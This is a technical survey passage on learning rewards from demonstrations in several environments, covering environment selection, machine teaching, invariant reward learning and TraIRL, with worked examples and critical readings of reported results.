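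Villin and colleagues extend the faster rate to several environments. Their learner requests demonstrations in n rounds, with m paths per round, and always picks the environment expected to give the most new information. After a warm-up period, its worst regret over the available environments falls roughly as d⋆d_U/(nm). Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the environments together reveal, which is at most 99 for a table with 20 states and 5 actions. The factor d⋆ grows with d_U and reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The rate does not depend on the number of environments, so adding redundant ones does not worsen it after the warm-up.

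Similar environments still lengthen the warm-up, which ends only when the demonstrations give enough information about the least-known of these directions. The required amount grows with the fourth power of the path length. In the two-state world, the information that the second expert gives about the value gap shrinks roughly like p² when p is small, so a failure rate ten times smaller would make the guaranteed warm-up about a hundred times longer. Villin and colleagues consider the requirement conservative because their method did well in experiments with much less warm-up.

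For an environment outside the available set, their bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term covers the directions that none of the available environments reveals, and it grows with how strongly the best behaviour in the new environment depends on them. The rain bonus would fall under this term once someone installs sprinklers. Directions that the available environments reveal only faintly fall under the first term, but they can make its constants very large.

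Several demonstrators can also supply different information without facing different dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far from optimal it is. Each limit rules out some rewards, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink as demonstrators are added. One of the paper's guarantees holds without a near-optimal demonstrator, as long as the demonstrations cover enough of the environment. But if all the demonstrators act in one environment, their demonstrations still can't rule out shaping terms.

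### When the dynamics are estimates too

Errors in the assumed dynamics have the same kind of effect as errors in the policies. Suppose the observer knows both policies exactly but assumes that "switch" fails with probability p = 0.01, when the true value is 0.02. The formula then gives a value gap of 2.02 instead of 1. If the observer assumes p = 0.50 and the true value is 0.51, the same error of 0.01 gives a gap of 1.04.

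Rolland and colleagues gave a safety margin for the rank test that guards against such errors. In the two-state world, the second smallest singular value of M must exceed 1.8ε, where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. For the pair where "switch" fails half the time, that singular value is 0.042, so ε must be below 0.023. For p = 0.01, it is 0.00067, so ε must be below 0.0004.

They also worked out how much data such accuracy takes. With N sampled transitions for each state and action, the error in every transition matrix is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

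|S| √( log(|S||A|/δ) / (2N) ) + 2(|S| + 1) log(|S||A|/δ) / (3N).

For small ε the first term dominates, so N must grow like 1/ε². Under an earlier bound they cite, N would have had to grow like 1/ε⁴. At 95 per cent confidence, the two-state world needs about 17,000 samples of each state and action when p = 0.5, and about 63 million when p = 0.01. Passing the test with this margin shows only that the true matrices have the required rank, and the observer would still need more than a billion choices from each expert to learn a good reward when p = 0.01.

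The principal angles are less sensitive to errors than the rank. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the sine of each angle changes by at most γ/(1 − γ) · √(|S|/|A|) times the sum of the errors in the two sets of transition matrices. In the two-state world, an error of 0.001 in each set could shift the angle by about one degree. That shift is negligible if the measured angle is 84 degrees, but if it is 0.3 degrees, the observer can't tell the environments apart.

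The environment where the agent will work may also be known only from records. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies one expert in a source environment and a target environment with recorded transitions but no expert and no rewards. To remove the ambiguity in the reward, the analyst assumes what a chosen policy earns on average in each state, much as one would fix the reward of an anchor action. The obvious approach is then to learn the reward from the source and plan with it in the target, but errors in the learned reward carry over directly into the plan.

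Their alternative solves the equations for both environments together, so a small error in solving the source equations has no first-order effect on the target values. Errors in the estimated transitions still affect both approaches. They prove bounds on regret, provided that the source records cover the states and actions that matter in the target, and they test the two approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment. If the analyst's assumption about the chosen policy is wrong, the learned reward contains a shaping term from the source environment, and more data from either environment will not remove it.

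## 2022–2026: selecting the environments in which to ask for demonstrations

An observer who picks a poor second environment may need a billion more recorded choices to make up for it. People who collect demonstrations can usually influence where the expert acts, because moving a few obstacles costs less than another hour of a skilled operator's time. Amin and Singh chose mazes one at a time in 2016, but their demonstrator never made a mistake and showed its whole policy. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis, works with recorded paths from an imperfect expert. The first version, posted in October 2022, had only a Bayesian method for small problems, and the final version, from 2024, added a neural-network method for simulated robots.

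### Where the current guess would do worst

The learner has m rounds and a set of environments to choose from. It represents its beliefs about the reward as a probability distribution P over reward functions that depend only on the state. In each round it picks an environment, records the expert's path there, and updates P.

The learner picks environments by Bayesian regret. For a policy π in an environment with dynamics T, this is

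BR(T,π) = E_{R~P} [ V*_R(T) − V^π_R(T) ].

V^π_R(T) is the expected discounted reward of π if the true reward is R, and V*_R(T) is the most that any policy could earn. The next environment is the one that solves

max_T min_π BR(T,π).

For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the smallest average loss, given its uncertainty about the reward. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where this loss is largest.

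The inner minimum is easy to compute. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the candidate rewards equals its value under their average, R̄. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the optimal policy for R̄.

The conference slides for the paper give an example with two candidate rewards, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and γ = 0.9. In one maze, the policy planned for R̄ reaches a goal in six steps whichever candidate is right, so the regret is zero. In the other maze, that policy leads the agent in six steps to a square that is a goal only under the second candidate. If the first candidate is right, the agent gets no reward, while an expert would have reached the real goal in twelve steps. The regret is 0.3 × 0.9¹² ≈ 0.085 (the slide gives 0.06), so the learner picks this maze, where the expert's path will show which candidate is right.

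A demonstration in any environment with positive regret gives some information about the reward. If one policy were optimal under every candidate reward, the regret would be zero. When the regret is positive, an optimal expert's behavior must be suboptimal under at least one candidate, and that candidate loses probability. The regret is zero in a maze where the expert can't move, because every policy earns the same reward there. It is also zero in an environment where the candidates differ only by a bonus for rain, which no policy can influence. A rule that picked environments only by the learner's uncertainty could still request demonstrations in such environments.

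Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the regret reaches zero in every available environment, the policy planned for R̄ is optimal in all of them under every candidate reward with positive probability. These candidates include the true reward if P gives it positive probability. But their expert model gives every action some probability, so no demonstration completely rules out a candidate. In practice, the learner uses a finite sample of rewards from P, and zero regret on that sample is strong evidence, but not proof, that the policy is optimal. The result covers only the available environments.

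### Searching through the environments

The set may be far too large to check one environment at a time. In one of the experiments, the learner can choose among 15 transition matrices in each of 50 states, which makes more than 10⁵⁸ environments. When the choice in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a version of value iteration, the standard planning method that updates the value of each state from the values of its neighbours. It keeps one table of values for each sampled reward R and one for R̄, and repeats these steps for every state s:

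1. It picks the matrix T_s with the largest gap between E_R[ max_a T_{s,a}·V_R ] and max_b T_{s,b}·V_R̄.
2. It updates V_R(s) for every sampled reward, and V_R̄(s), using that matrix.

Each pass compares only 750 matrices, but the result is approximate. Picking the widest gap in every state may not give the widest gap at the start, because the gap in one state depends on the candidates' separate values in the next states, not only on the gaps there.

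A simulated robot has a simulator but no transition matrices, so the program takes a handful of candidate environments and trains policies in each by reinforcement learning. One policy maximises the current best guess of the reward, and a separate policy maximises each of the other reward estimates. The regret is the sum, over those other estimates, of how far the best-guess policy falls short of the policy trained on that estimate, when both are scored by that estimate.

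This procedure takes a lot of computation because the number of estimates grows with every round. Running five rounds with five candidate environments per round requires 70 policy trainings, and running ten rounds with ten candidates per round requires 540. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that five rounds took between half a day and a full day on one machine.

### Pooling the demonstrations

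The Bayesian version, ED-BIRL, multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrations from all the environments, as Nakata and Arai did in 2019, and includes the normalization over actions that is missing from their printed formula. It can also infer how reliably the expert picks good actions, so the analyst doesn't have to know this in advance.

The neural-network version builds on Fu and colleagues' AIRL. In the multi-environment extension, AIRL-ME, each environment i has its own policy π_i and its own discriminator, built from

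f_i(s,s') = g(s) + γh_i(s') − h_i(s).

All the environments share the reward network g, and each has its own shaping network h_i. Training alternates between discriminator and policy updates, as in ordinary AIRL, and each policy runs in its own simulator. At the end, the program keeps only g.

Kleine Buening and colleagues let g depend only on the state, arguing that the meaning of an action changes with the dynamics. Learning from several environments doesn't require this restriction, since Rolland and colleagues' rank condition covers rewards that depend on actions. The restriction also prevents g from representing the true reward in Kleine Buening and colleagues' own continuous maze, because that reward includes a penalty for acting.

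AIRL returns a single reward rather than a distribution, so ED-AIRL, which selects environments for AIRL, needs a substitute for P. It runs ordinary AIRL separately on the demonstrations from each environment and gives the resulting estimates R₁, …, R_k equal probability. It uses the AIRL-ME reward, fitted to all the demonstrations, as the best guess.

This is a rough proxy for uncertainty. An estimate from the first environment keeps its full weight even after later demonstrations contradict it. In the second round, the program has data from only one environment, so it compares two estimates of the same reward from the same demonstrations. Its choice of the next environment then depends largely on how the two training runs happened to differ.

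### Mazes with three goals

In the first experiment, an expert walks through a small maze where three goal squares are worth 1 each and lava squares are worth −1, with γ = 0.9. The learner can add, remove or move obstacles but cannot change the goals or the lava. Over three rounds, it records two paths in each maze it picks.

An expert in a fixed maze always heads for the nearest goal, so a learner that never changed the maze found only that goal. ED-BIRL kept blocking the routes to goals it had already found, which sent the expert to another goal. After three rounds, ED-BIRL had located all three goals and all the lava strips. A third learner, which placed an obstacle on each square with probability 0.3, didn't find all three goals. Some of its mazes walled the expert in and so revealed nothing.

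In a second maze, ED-BIRL again found all three goals, but only some of the lava. The random learner had eight rounds this time, and obstacles were kept away from the expert's corner. It still missed some goals because the shortest route usually led to the same goal. The evidence consists mostly of pictures of the learned rewards, with no count of how often each method succeeded.

A numerical test used randomly generated environments with 50 states and 4 actions. The learner recorded one path per round for ten rounds, in environments that moved up to a quarter of the probability in each row of the base dynamics to other next states. Kleine Buening and colleagues then planned with the learned reward in 500 other environments and measured the loss under the true reward, averaged over five random problems. ED-BIRL had a lower loss in every round than learners that used randomly selected environments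 or a fixed environment. It also did slightly better than the fixed-environment learner when both were tested in the fixed environment. The loss of all three methods grew as the test environments moved further from the base.

### Robots under changed gravity

The larger experiments use a continuous maze and four simulated robots: Hopper (one leg), HalfCheetah (two legs), Swimmer (a chain of links) and Ant (four legs). For each task the researchers built 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing, by adding walls to the maze or changing gravity and the robots' bodies. Every method had 50 expert paths. The multi-environment methods spread these paths over 5 environments, or 10 for the maze, always starting with the unmodified environment.

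The researchers ran the standard transfer test on each learned reward in every test environment. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. Scores are averages over 10 runs (5 for the maze), with standard errors. RIME learns one robust policy from several environments, without a reward. GAIL copies the expert from the unmodified environment.

| Method | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
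|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen by regret (ED-AIRL) | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 | −86 ± 5 |
| Reward, environments chosen at random | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 |
| Reward, one environment (AIRL) | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 | −97 ± 5 |
| Policy from several environments (RIME) | −52 ± 3 | 53 ± 2 | −11 ± 9 | −4 ± 1 | −45 ± 8 |
| Copied policy (GAIL) | 17 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | −6 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 | 75 ± 4 |

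ED-AIRL could outperform ordinary AIRL because it uses several environments or because of how it chooses them. The random row, where the environments are chosen at random, separates these two effects. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the whole gain comes from using several environments, and random choice scores slightly higher than choice by regret, though within the noise. On the maze and Swimmer, choosing by regret adds 16 to 18 points, but these differences are only 1.2 to 1.5 times their combined standard error. The evidence that active selection "significantly improves" robustness is therefore weak for the robots. The evidence is stronger for the worst test environments, where the rule is meant to help. In the maze, the 25th-percentile score across test environments was 52 with selection and 30 without.

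In the continuous maze task, ED-AIRL picked a new maze after every five paths, and its score rose until it levelled off at about 65 after 25 paths from five mazes. Ordinary AIRL, which got all its paths from one maze, hardly improved with more paths. In that maze the expert always collected the targets in the order right, middle, left, and AIRL's reward favoured that order. When the right-hand target was walled off, this reward penalised the agent for collecting the others. The reward learned from several mazes favoured no particular order. Across five runs, ED-AIRL avoided a decoy in which the agent couldn't move, and mazes that resembled the first one.

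On Swimmer, copied policies beat the expert's score in the changed environments, so a learned reward was hardly needed. On Ant, every reward-learning method did worse than acting at random, while GAIL scored 75. AIRL is known to fail on the standard Ant, and Fu and colleagues had used a modified version. Adding environments didn't help on Ant because the method couldn't learn a usable reward from any of them.

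*AMBER*, presented by Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues at a 2024 workshop, generates environments based on how much information about the reward they are expected to give. The 2026 method by Villin and colleagues, which has faster rates, also selects environments by information instead of regret.

### What no feedback in one environment can reveal

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest set of demonstrations in one environment that a teacher who knows the reward could use to convey it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, which Ali Larian and colleagues at the University of Utah published in July 2026, extends the problem to several environments and to other kinds of feedback.

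The reward is again a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s,a). Let Φ(ξ) be the discounted feature count of a path ξ. If the teacher never errs, every piece of feedback becomes one or more inequalities

w·( Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻) ) ≥ 0,

where the teacher prefers ξ⁺ to ξ⁻. A demonstration is at least as good as every other path from the same start. The teacher can also compare two paths directly, correct a path the robot took, or press an emergency stop, which means that halting was better than carrying on. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a wedge, and a narrower wedge means less ambiguity.

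Larian and colleagues measured the wedge in a small grid with two features. With up to 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the narrowest wedge, because each one implies many inequalities. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the narrowest. The two-state world suggests why comparisons can do better. The reward r' = log π fits every demonstration there, but a comparison can rule it out. Consider a path that starts in A, switches to B and stays, and another that starts in B, switches to A, switches back and stays. The true reward gives them 9 and 9.1, so the teacher prefers the second. Under r' they earn −3.4 and −4.3, which ranks the first higher. Demonstrations never compare paths from different starting states, so ruling out r' without this comparison would take a second environment. The comparison does require a teacher who can say which of two starting points they would rather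 have.

Their theorem describes an ambiguity that even comparisons cannot remove. For each environment M_k, let V_k be the space spanned by the differences Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′) over all pairs of possible paths. If V₂ contains a direction outside V₁, then some false reward agrees with all possible feedback in M₁ but conflicts with some feedback in M₂.

To prove it, Larian and colleagues take a vector u that is perpendicular to everything in V₁ but not to everything in V₂. Adding any multiple of u to the true weights changes the total reward of every path in M₁ by the same amount, so the teacher's preferences in M₁ stay the same. In M₂, the rewards of at least two paths change by different amounts, and a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses the teacher's preference between them.

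The simplest case is the penalty for water on a map that has none. The theorem can identify a problem but cannot rule one out, because even when V₁ contains every direction that matters, the inequalities may leave a wide wedge of possible weights, as they did for the ratio of grass to road. To see how much the layout matters, Larian and colleagues drew 200 random two-by-three grids and worked out what all the optimal demonstrations in each would imply. Some grids narrowed the two weights to a thin wedge, while others left much of the range open.

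### Choosing environments, then queries

The method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), starts from a list of every inequality that the available feedback could produce in the training environments, then makes two passes.

1. It picks the environment that can produce the most inequalities on the list, then the one that adds the most new ones, and so on until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
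2. Within those environments, it picks the piece of feedback that covers the most inequalities, then the one that adds the most new ones, until the list is covered again.

Suppose one layout can produce inequalities 1 to 4, a second 3 to 5, and a third 5 and 6. HSCOT picks the first layout and then the third, because the third adds two new inequalities and the second would add only one. The teacher never uses the second layout, even though it can produce more inequalities than the third.

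Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on two small domains with deterministic moves. GridWorld is a 6 × 6 grid with random features. LavaMiniGrid has four features, weighted −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for lava, −2 for being next to lava and −0.05 for each step. Each domain had 50 layouts with the same true weights, 10 of them held out from teaching. A learner inferred the weights with a maximum-margin method, and the researchers measured its regret on the held-out layouts over 10 random seeds. The baseline, uniform teaching, drew the same amount of feedback at random from the training layouts.

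On the held-out layouts, HSCOT's regret was zero in GridWorld with every kind of feedback and close to zero in LavaMiniGrid. Uniform teaching had clearly higher regret in GridWorld and some regret in LavaMiniGrid. In LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT did worst with emergency stops. Across all 50 layouts mapped in the appendix, its mean regret was 0.188 with stops and zero with the other three kinds of feedback.

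The next table gives the average number of layouts in which each method asked for feedback.

| Feedback | GridWorld, HSCOT | GridWorld, uniform | LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT | LavaMiniGrid, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

A few layouts were enough to teach a reward that worked on ten new ones. The amount of feedback was probably small too. If uniform teaching was equally likely to pick each of the 40 training layouts, 5.2 different layouts correspond to five or six demonstrations.

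Uniform teaching used more layouts than HSCOT in every row and still did worse, so their number doesn't explain the difference. Larian and colleagues credit the selection of environments, but their experiment can't show this because HSCOT also selects the feedback within each environment. A version that picked layouts greedily and feedback at random would have separated the two effects. They also report that HSCOT covered the whole list of inequalities while uniform teaching covered a small fraction, but HSCOT's full coverage was inevitable because it runs until it has covered the list.

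### Who has to know what

HSCOT's teacher knows the true weights and the dynamics of every training environment. It cannot list the inequalities without the weights, which determine the direction of each one. Someone who has the weights as numbers could give them to the robot directly, so HSCOT is more useful as a benchmark that indicates how few environments a learner without that knowledge could need.

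Kleine Buening and colleagues' learner doesn't know the reward, which is the more common situation, and it chooses each environment based on what the expert did in the earlier ones. It still needs the transition probabilities, or a simulator, for every environment it considers. Larian and colleagues didn't test HSCOT against it. Part of their theory would also apply to a learner that doesn't know the reward, because the spaces V_k depend only on the features and the dynamics. An analyst could compute these spaces before asking for any demonstrations, and drop environments that add no new direction.

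HSCOT's experiments found zero regret, but they also test a mild kind of transfer. The rewards are linear in features the learner already knows, and LavaMiniGrid has only four weights to find. Moves never fail at random. Layouts differ in where the lava, the goal and the other features lie and in where each move leads, so the held-out layouts resemble Ratliff and colleagues' new maps more than a robot with a different mass. The training and test layouts also come from the same generator. Larian and colleagues name continuous problems and noisy human feedback as the next steps.

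The experts in both projects were simulated policies, which can be trained afresh in any environment, whereas a human operator has to get used to each new machine before giving useful demonstrations. HSCOT partly accounts for this by minimising the number of environments first and the amount of feedback second. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could build a few new environments in each round and have the program choose among those, instead of building them all in advance.

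Other researchers have people write down rewards instead of giving demonstrations. In He and Dragan's method, a program takes an engineer's current reward and proposes a new environment where it may fail, such as a different highway merge. The engineer then revises the reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then infer a common reward from all of them. They tested this with people in a grid world and on a motion-planning task.

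## 2022–2026: learning what stays the same across dynamics

An analyst can't apply the rank condition to a walking robot because it has no table of transition probabilities. But its designers usually have a simulator, where they can change gravity or disable a leg and train a new expert for each version. Since 2022, several groups have trained neural networks on demonstrations from a few such versions. They look for something the experts have in common and try to use it in an environment with few or no demonstrations.

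### One policy for several experts

RIME, introduced by Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, is a baseline in the environment-selection experiments. It learns a policy but no reward. The method treats a robot's dynamics as depending on a number such as the strength of gravity. The researchers sample a few values, for example 50, 100 and 150 per cent of normal gravity, and collect demonstrations from a separate expert at each. The learner practises in all of these environments to learn a single policy that works across the whole range without estimating the strength of gravity.

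Demonstrations from several environments did not suffice by themselves. When the learner practised only under normal gravity and imitated whichever expert its behaviour resembled least, it coped with changes better than an ordinary imitation learner, but not well enough. RIME therefore minimises

E_s [ Σ_j w_j(s) JS( π(·|s), π_j(·|s) ) ].

The states s come from the learner's runs in all the environments, π_j is the policy of expert j, and the weights w_j(s) add up to one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

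GAIL instead matches how often the expert and the learner take each action in each state. Chae and colleagues argue that these frequencies, averaged over several environments, no longer determine the policy. This looks wrong, because in every environment the frequency of an action in a state is π(a|s) times the frequency of the state, so dividing the average by its sum over actions recovers π in every state the agent visits. A better reason to avoid matching frequencies is that the experts follow different policies under different dynamics, and a single policy may not be able to reproduce all their frequencies.

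For the same reason, RIME has to compromise between the experts. In state A of the two-state world, the expert presses "switch" with probability 0.711 under the original wiring and 0.289 with crossed wires. If both experts have equal weight, the policy closest to them presses "switch" half the time and spends half its time in B under either wiring, whereas an agent that planned with the shared reward would spend 71 per cent of its time there. RIME is therefore suited to changes in dynamics that call for similar actions.

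### Penalising what only some demonstrators do

Pooling can also introduce errors. Suppose two people drive to the same office and one always stops at a bakery. Trips in the pooled data pass the bakery more often than the learner's early trips do, so a discriminator trained to tell them apart may reward passing it. A policy trained on this reward may head for the bakery on a new road network.

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, call such links spurious correlations. They keep the demonstrations from each source separate and add a training penalty so that the reward relies on features whose link with expert behaviour is the same in every source. The penalty therefore favours arriving at the office, which marks expert behaviour in both sources, over passing the bakery, which marks it in only one. Training could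 instead optimise for the source that the reward fits worst, but they warn that this can put too much weight on one unusual demonstrator.

They note that the sources could differ in their dynamics, starting states or demonstrators' preferences, and they study differences in preferences. The dynamics change only in the transfer test, where they report that policies trained on the penalised rewards do better. The penalty can therefore remove a demonstrator's quirks, but when the sources share the same dynamics, a shaping term that fits all of them may remain in the learned reward.

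If the dynamics did differ between sources, a penalty of this kind could remove too much from the reward. In A, the expert with the original wiring typically presses "switch" and the expert with crossed wires typically doesn't, although they share a reward. A penalty on the link between actions and expert behaviour would remove the actions from the reward. This is harmful if pressing a button lowers the true reward, but not if the true reward depends only on the state. AIRL-ME, the multi-environment version of AIRL, avoids the problem because each environment has its own shaping network.

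### A reward on abstract states

Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, use a simulated ant as their motivating example. Two ants with different legs disabled move their legs differently, but their torsos move in much the same way, so a reward that depends on the torso should also work for an ant with other legs disabled. Their method, TraIRL, is designed to find this kind of shared state description automatically from experts' recorded states, without their actions.

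An encoder network, shared by all the source environments, turns each state s into a shorter list of numbers z, the abstract state. The ant's 27 numbers become 16, and the half-cheetah's 17 become 10. Each source environment i also has its own decoder q_i, which tries to reconstruct s from z. The encoder and decoders maximise

Σ_i ( E[ log q_i(s|z) ] − 0.1 KL( p(z|s) ‖ N(0,I) ) ).

The first term measures how well the decoders reconstruct the states. The KL term keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal, which limits how much information z can carry. Because each decoder handles only one environment, z doesn't need to encode facts that are fixed in that environment, such as which leg is disabled.

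A discriminator D(z) then learns to give high scores to the experts' abstract states and low scores to the learners'. A penalty keeps the slope of D close to 1. Under this limit, the largest possible gap between the two average scores is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match the other. The encoder also trains on this gap, so that z keeps the information that separates experts from learners.

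The reward R(z) is a separate, small network. Its parameters θ move in the direction

Σ_i cov( D(z), ∇_θ R(z) ),

where the covariance is over a half-and-half mixture of expert and learner states. To see what this does, suppose R were a table with one entry for each abstract state. The entry for z would then change in proportion to p(z)(D(z) − D̄), where p(z) is how common z is and D̄ is the average score. The reward rises where the discriminator's score is above average and falls where it is below. Once the learners visit the same abstract states as the experts, D has nothing left to separate and the reward stops changing.

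TraIRL trains a separate policy in each source environment, using the current reward. It has no shaping networks, because the reinforcement learning in each environment estimates that environment's values separately. For the target environment, TraIRL freezes the encoder and the reward and uses them to train a new policy. This step needs a simulator of the target but no demonstrations from it.

### Two disabled robots and a third

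Gui and Doshi used two source environments for each robot, with 50 expert trajectories from each. For the half-cheetah, one source had the rear leg disabled and the other had the front leg disabled, while both legs worked in the target. For the ant, one source had legs 1 and 2 disabled and the other had legs 0 and 3 disabled, while the targets had other pairs disabled. I2L, one of the baselines, imitates from states alone when the expert and the learner have different dynamics. The table shows the true reward each method earned in the target.

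| Method | Half-cheetah, both legs working | Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL-ME | 3,726 | 2,098 | 2,190 |
| RIME | 4,061 | 2,191 | 2,188 |
| I2L | 4,513 | 2,585 | 2,618 |
| TraIRL | 5,835 | 2,918 | 3,157 |
| Expert | 6,420 | 3,369 | 3,591 |

TraIRL reaches 87 to 91 per cent of the expert's score. A second source environment seems to matter a great deal. When Gui and Doshi learned a reward only from the half-cheetah with its rear leg disabled, a new policy trained on that reward scored 3,159 on the intact robot and 533 on the one with its front leg disabled. When they learned the reward only from the robot with its front leg disabled, the new policy scored 3,352 on the intact robot and 832 on the one with its rear leg disabled.

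Gui and Doshi then used ten source environments for the ant, one for each pair and each trio of legs disabled, and five targets with one leg or none disabled. TraIRL reached 87 to 94 per cent of the expert's score, while I2L, the best baseline, reached 74 to 79 per cent. They conclude that the reward transfers better when it is learned from more sources. The experiment can't show this, because its targets differed from those in the two-source experiment.

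All the methods failed on one target, where only leg 0 worked. Leg 0 was disabled in both source environments, so although their dynamics differed, neither showed how an expert uses it. TraIRL scored 152 and the baselines between 131 and 169, while the expert scored 1,655. When Gui and Doshi trained a new encoder using one expert trajectory from the target and kept the old reward, the score rose to 1,397.

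### Choosing the settings without seeing the target

TraIRL's lead depends on the strength of the penalty on the discriminator's slope. The next table shows the half-cheetah's scores at four strengths.

| Strength of the penalty | Source, rear leg disabled | Source, front leg disabled | Target, both legs working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,646 | 4,602 | 3,228 |
| 5 | 4,499 | 4,314 | 3,989 |
| 10 | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
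| 100 | 173 | 156 | 150 |

The weakest penalty scores best in both source environments, but in the target it scores much worse than a penalty of strength 10. Someone who had only the source environments would have chosen the weakest penalty. Choosing 10 requires the true reward in the target, which a real user doesn't have.

The weight on the KL term has a similar effect. The target score is 5,835 at a weight of 0.1 and 4,089 at 0.5. At 0.05 and 0.25 it is about 4,550, barely above I2L's 4,513. The baselines ran with their default settings. Gui and Doshi report 5,835 in their table but 4,746 in their text for the same setting, and they don't explain the difference.

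The abstraction alone does not account for the results. AIRL trained on the same abstract states scored 2,272 and 2,766 on the two ant targets, against 2,918 and 3,157 for TraIRL. The TraIRL paper attributes the difference to the separate reward network, which picks up the main pattern in the discriminator's scores and less of the detail. Without the autoencoder's reconstruction loss, TraIRL still did well in both half-cheetah sources but scored only 1,084 in the target.

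### What the transfer theorem guarantees

Gui and Doshi also give a theorem on when the reward transfers. Let ρ*_t be the distribution of abstract states that an optimal policy visits in the target, ρ*_i the experts' distribution in source i, and ρ_i the distribution for a policy trained on the learned reward in source i. By the triangle inequality,

W(ρ*_t, ρ_i) ≤ W(ρ*_t, ρ*_i) + W(ρ*_i, ρ_i),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. If both distances on the right are small, so is the one on the left, and they call such a reward transferable.

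None of these distributions describes a policy trained on the learned reward in the target, so the theorem doesn't bound the regret there. If an encoder gave every state the same z, all three distances would be zero and any reward would be transferable by this definition, even though a reward on that z would have the same value in every state.

To support the first condition, they measured distances between experts. On the half-cheetah, the distance from a source to the target was 0.55 or 0.62 between abstract states and 2.10 or 2.83 between raw states. The abstract and raw distances aren't comparable, because halving every z would halve the abstract distances without changing what the abstract states represent. A fairer measure is the ratio of the target's distance from the sources to the sources' distance from each other. For the ant, that ratio is 2.2 to 2.5 with abstract states and 1.6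 to 1.7 with raw states, so the abstraction moved the target relatively further away.

They also argue that the learned reward doesn't depend on the dynamics, citing Fu and colleagues' theorem that a state-only reward is identified when all the states are linked. Their three-state example shows that merging two states can create the missing links. Similarly, if the abstraction left out tile colour on the chequered floor, the reward couldn't include the false colour bonus. But TraIRL's training doesn't check whether the abstract states are linked. Fu and colleagues' proof also requires each action to have only one possible outcome in each state, and merging states can make an action's outcome look random.

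### What an abstraction can leave out

A reward on z can match the true reward only if states that share a z have the same true reward. In the chequered room, if someone actually preferred black tiles, the learned reward would leave out that preference along with the false bonus.

Because TraIRL uses a separate decoder for each source, z may omit features that affect the reward but never change within a source. Suppose that one source road is always icy and the other always dry, and that the driver likes to go slowly on ice. The state records the ice, but each decoder can reconstruct it without z because it is constant in that source. If z omits it, the reward can't favour different speeds on the two surfaces. The shared discriminator D puts some pressure on the encoder to keep the ice, since a slow expert on ice and a fast one on a dry road are easier to recognise when D can tell the roads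 apart, but this doesn't guarantee that z will retain it.

Both robots' standard rewards also subtract a penalty for large motor commands. TraIRL can't represent this penalty directly, because its reward depends only on the state.

The clearest example of a missing feature comes from Gui and Doshi's simulated care robot. The reward was learned from two feeding tasks, one with a person who sat still and one with a person who had tremors, and then used to train a policy for scratching an itch. A policy trained only on TraIRL's learned reward scored −20.1, slightly worse than I2L's −19.6, while the expert scored −1.2. After Gui and Doshi added a hand-written bonus for reaching the goal, TraIRL scored −3.8 and I2L −10.1. They acknowledge that an abstraction may suppress features that matter for the target task, but here no reward learned from feeding could have contained the new goal. They report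 no score for a policy trained on the bonus alone, so it is unclear how much the learned reward contributed.

### High scores and the true reward

A high score in the target shows that the learned reward is a good training signal there, but it is much weaker evidence that the reward is the demonstrators' own. In the two-state world, suppose the learned reward is 0 in A and 3 in B, three times the true difference. With crossed wires, the soft-optimal agent for this reward spends 94 per cent of its time in B and earns an average true reward of 0.94 per step. The soft-optimal agent for the true reward earns 0.71, because the entropy bonus affects its behaviour more when the reward difference is smaller. The wrong reward therefore scores higher in these experiments, which measure true reward without the entropy bonus.

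Running robots make this problem worse because their standard reward is mostly forward speed. Gui and Doshi varied each number in the state in turn and measured how much z changed. For both robots, z responded most to forward speed. The abstraction therefore captured the most important feature, but any reward that rises with speed would probably score well on an intact half-cheetah, regardless of how it valued effort or falling over. Gui and Doshi did not compare TraIRL with a hand-written reward for speed.

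TraIRL's transfer from the ant to the half-cheetah raises the same question. With one expert trajectory from the half-cheetah, it scored 5,379, or 84 per cent of the expert's score. A version without half-cheetah demonstrations scored 4,822, but an engineer had to specify that the goal was high forward speed, which makes up most of the true reward.

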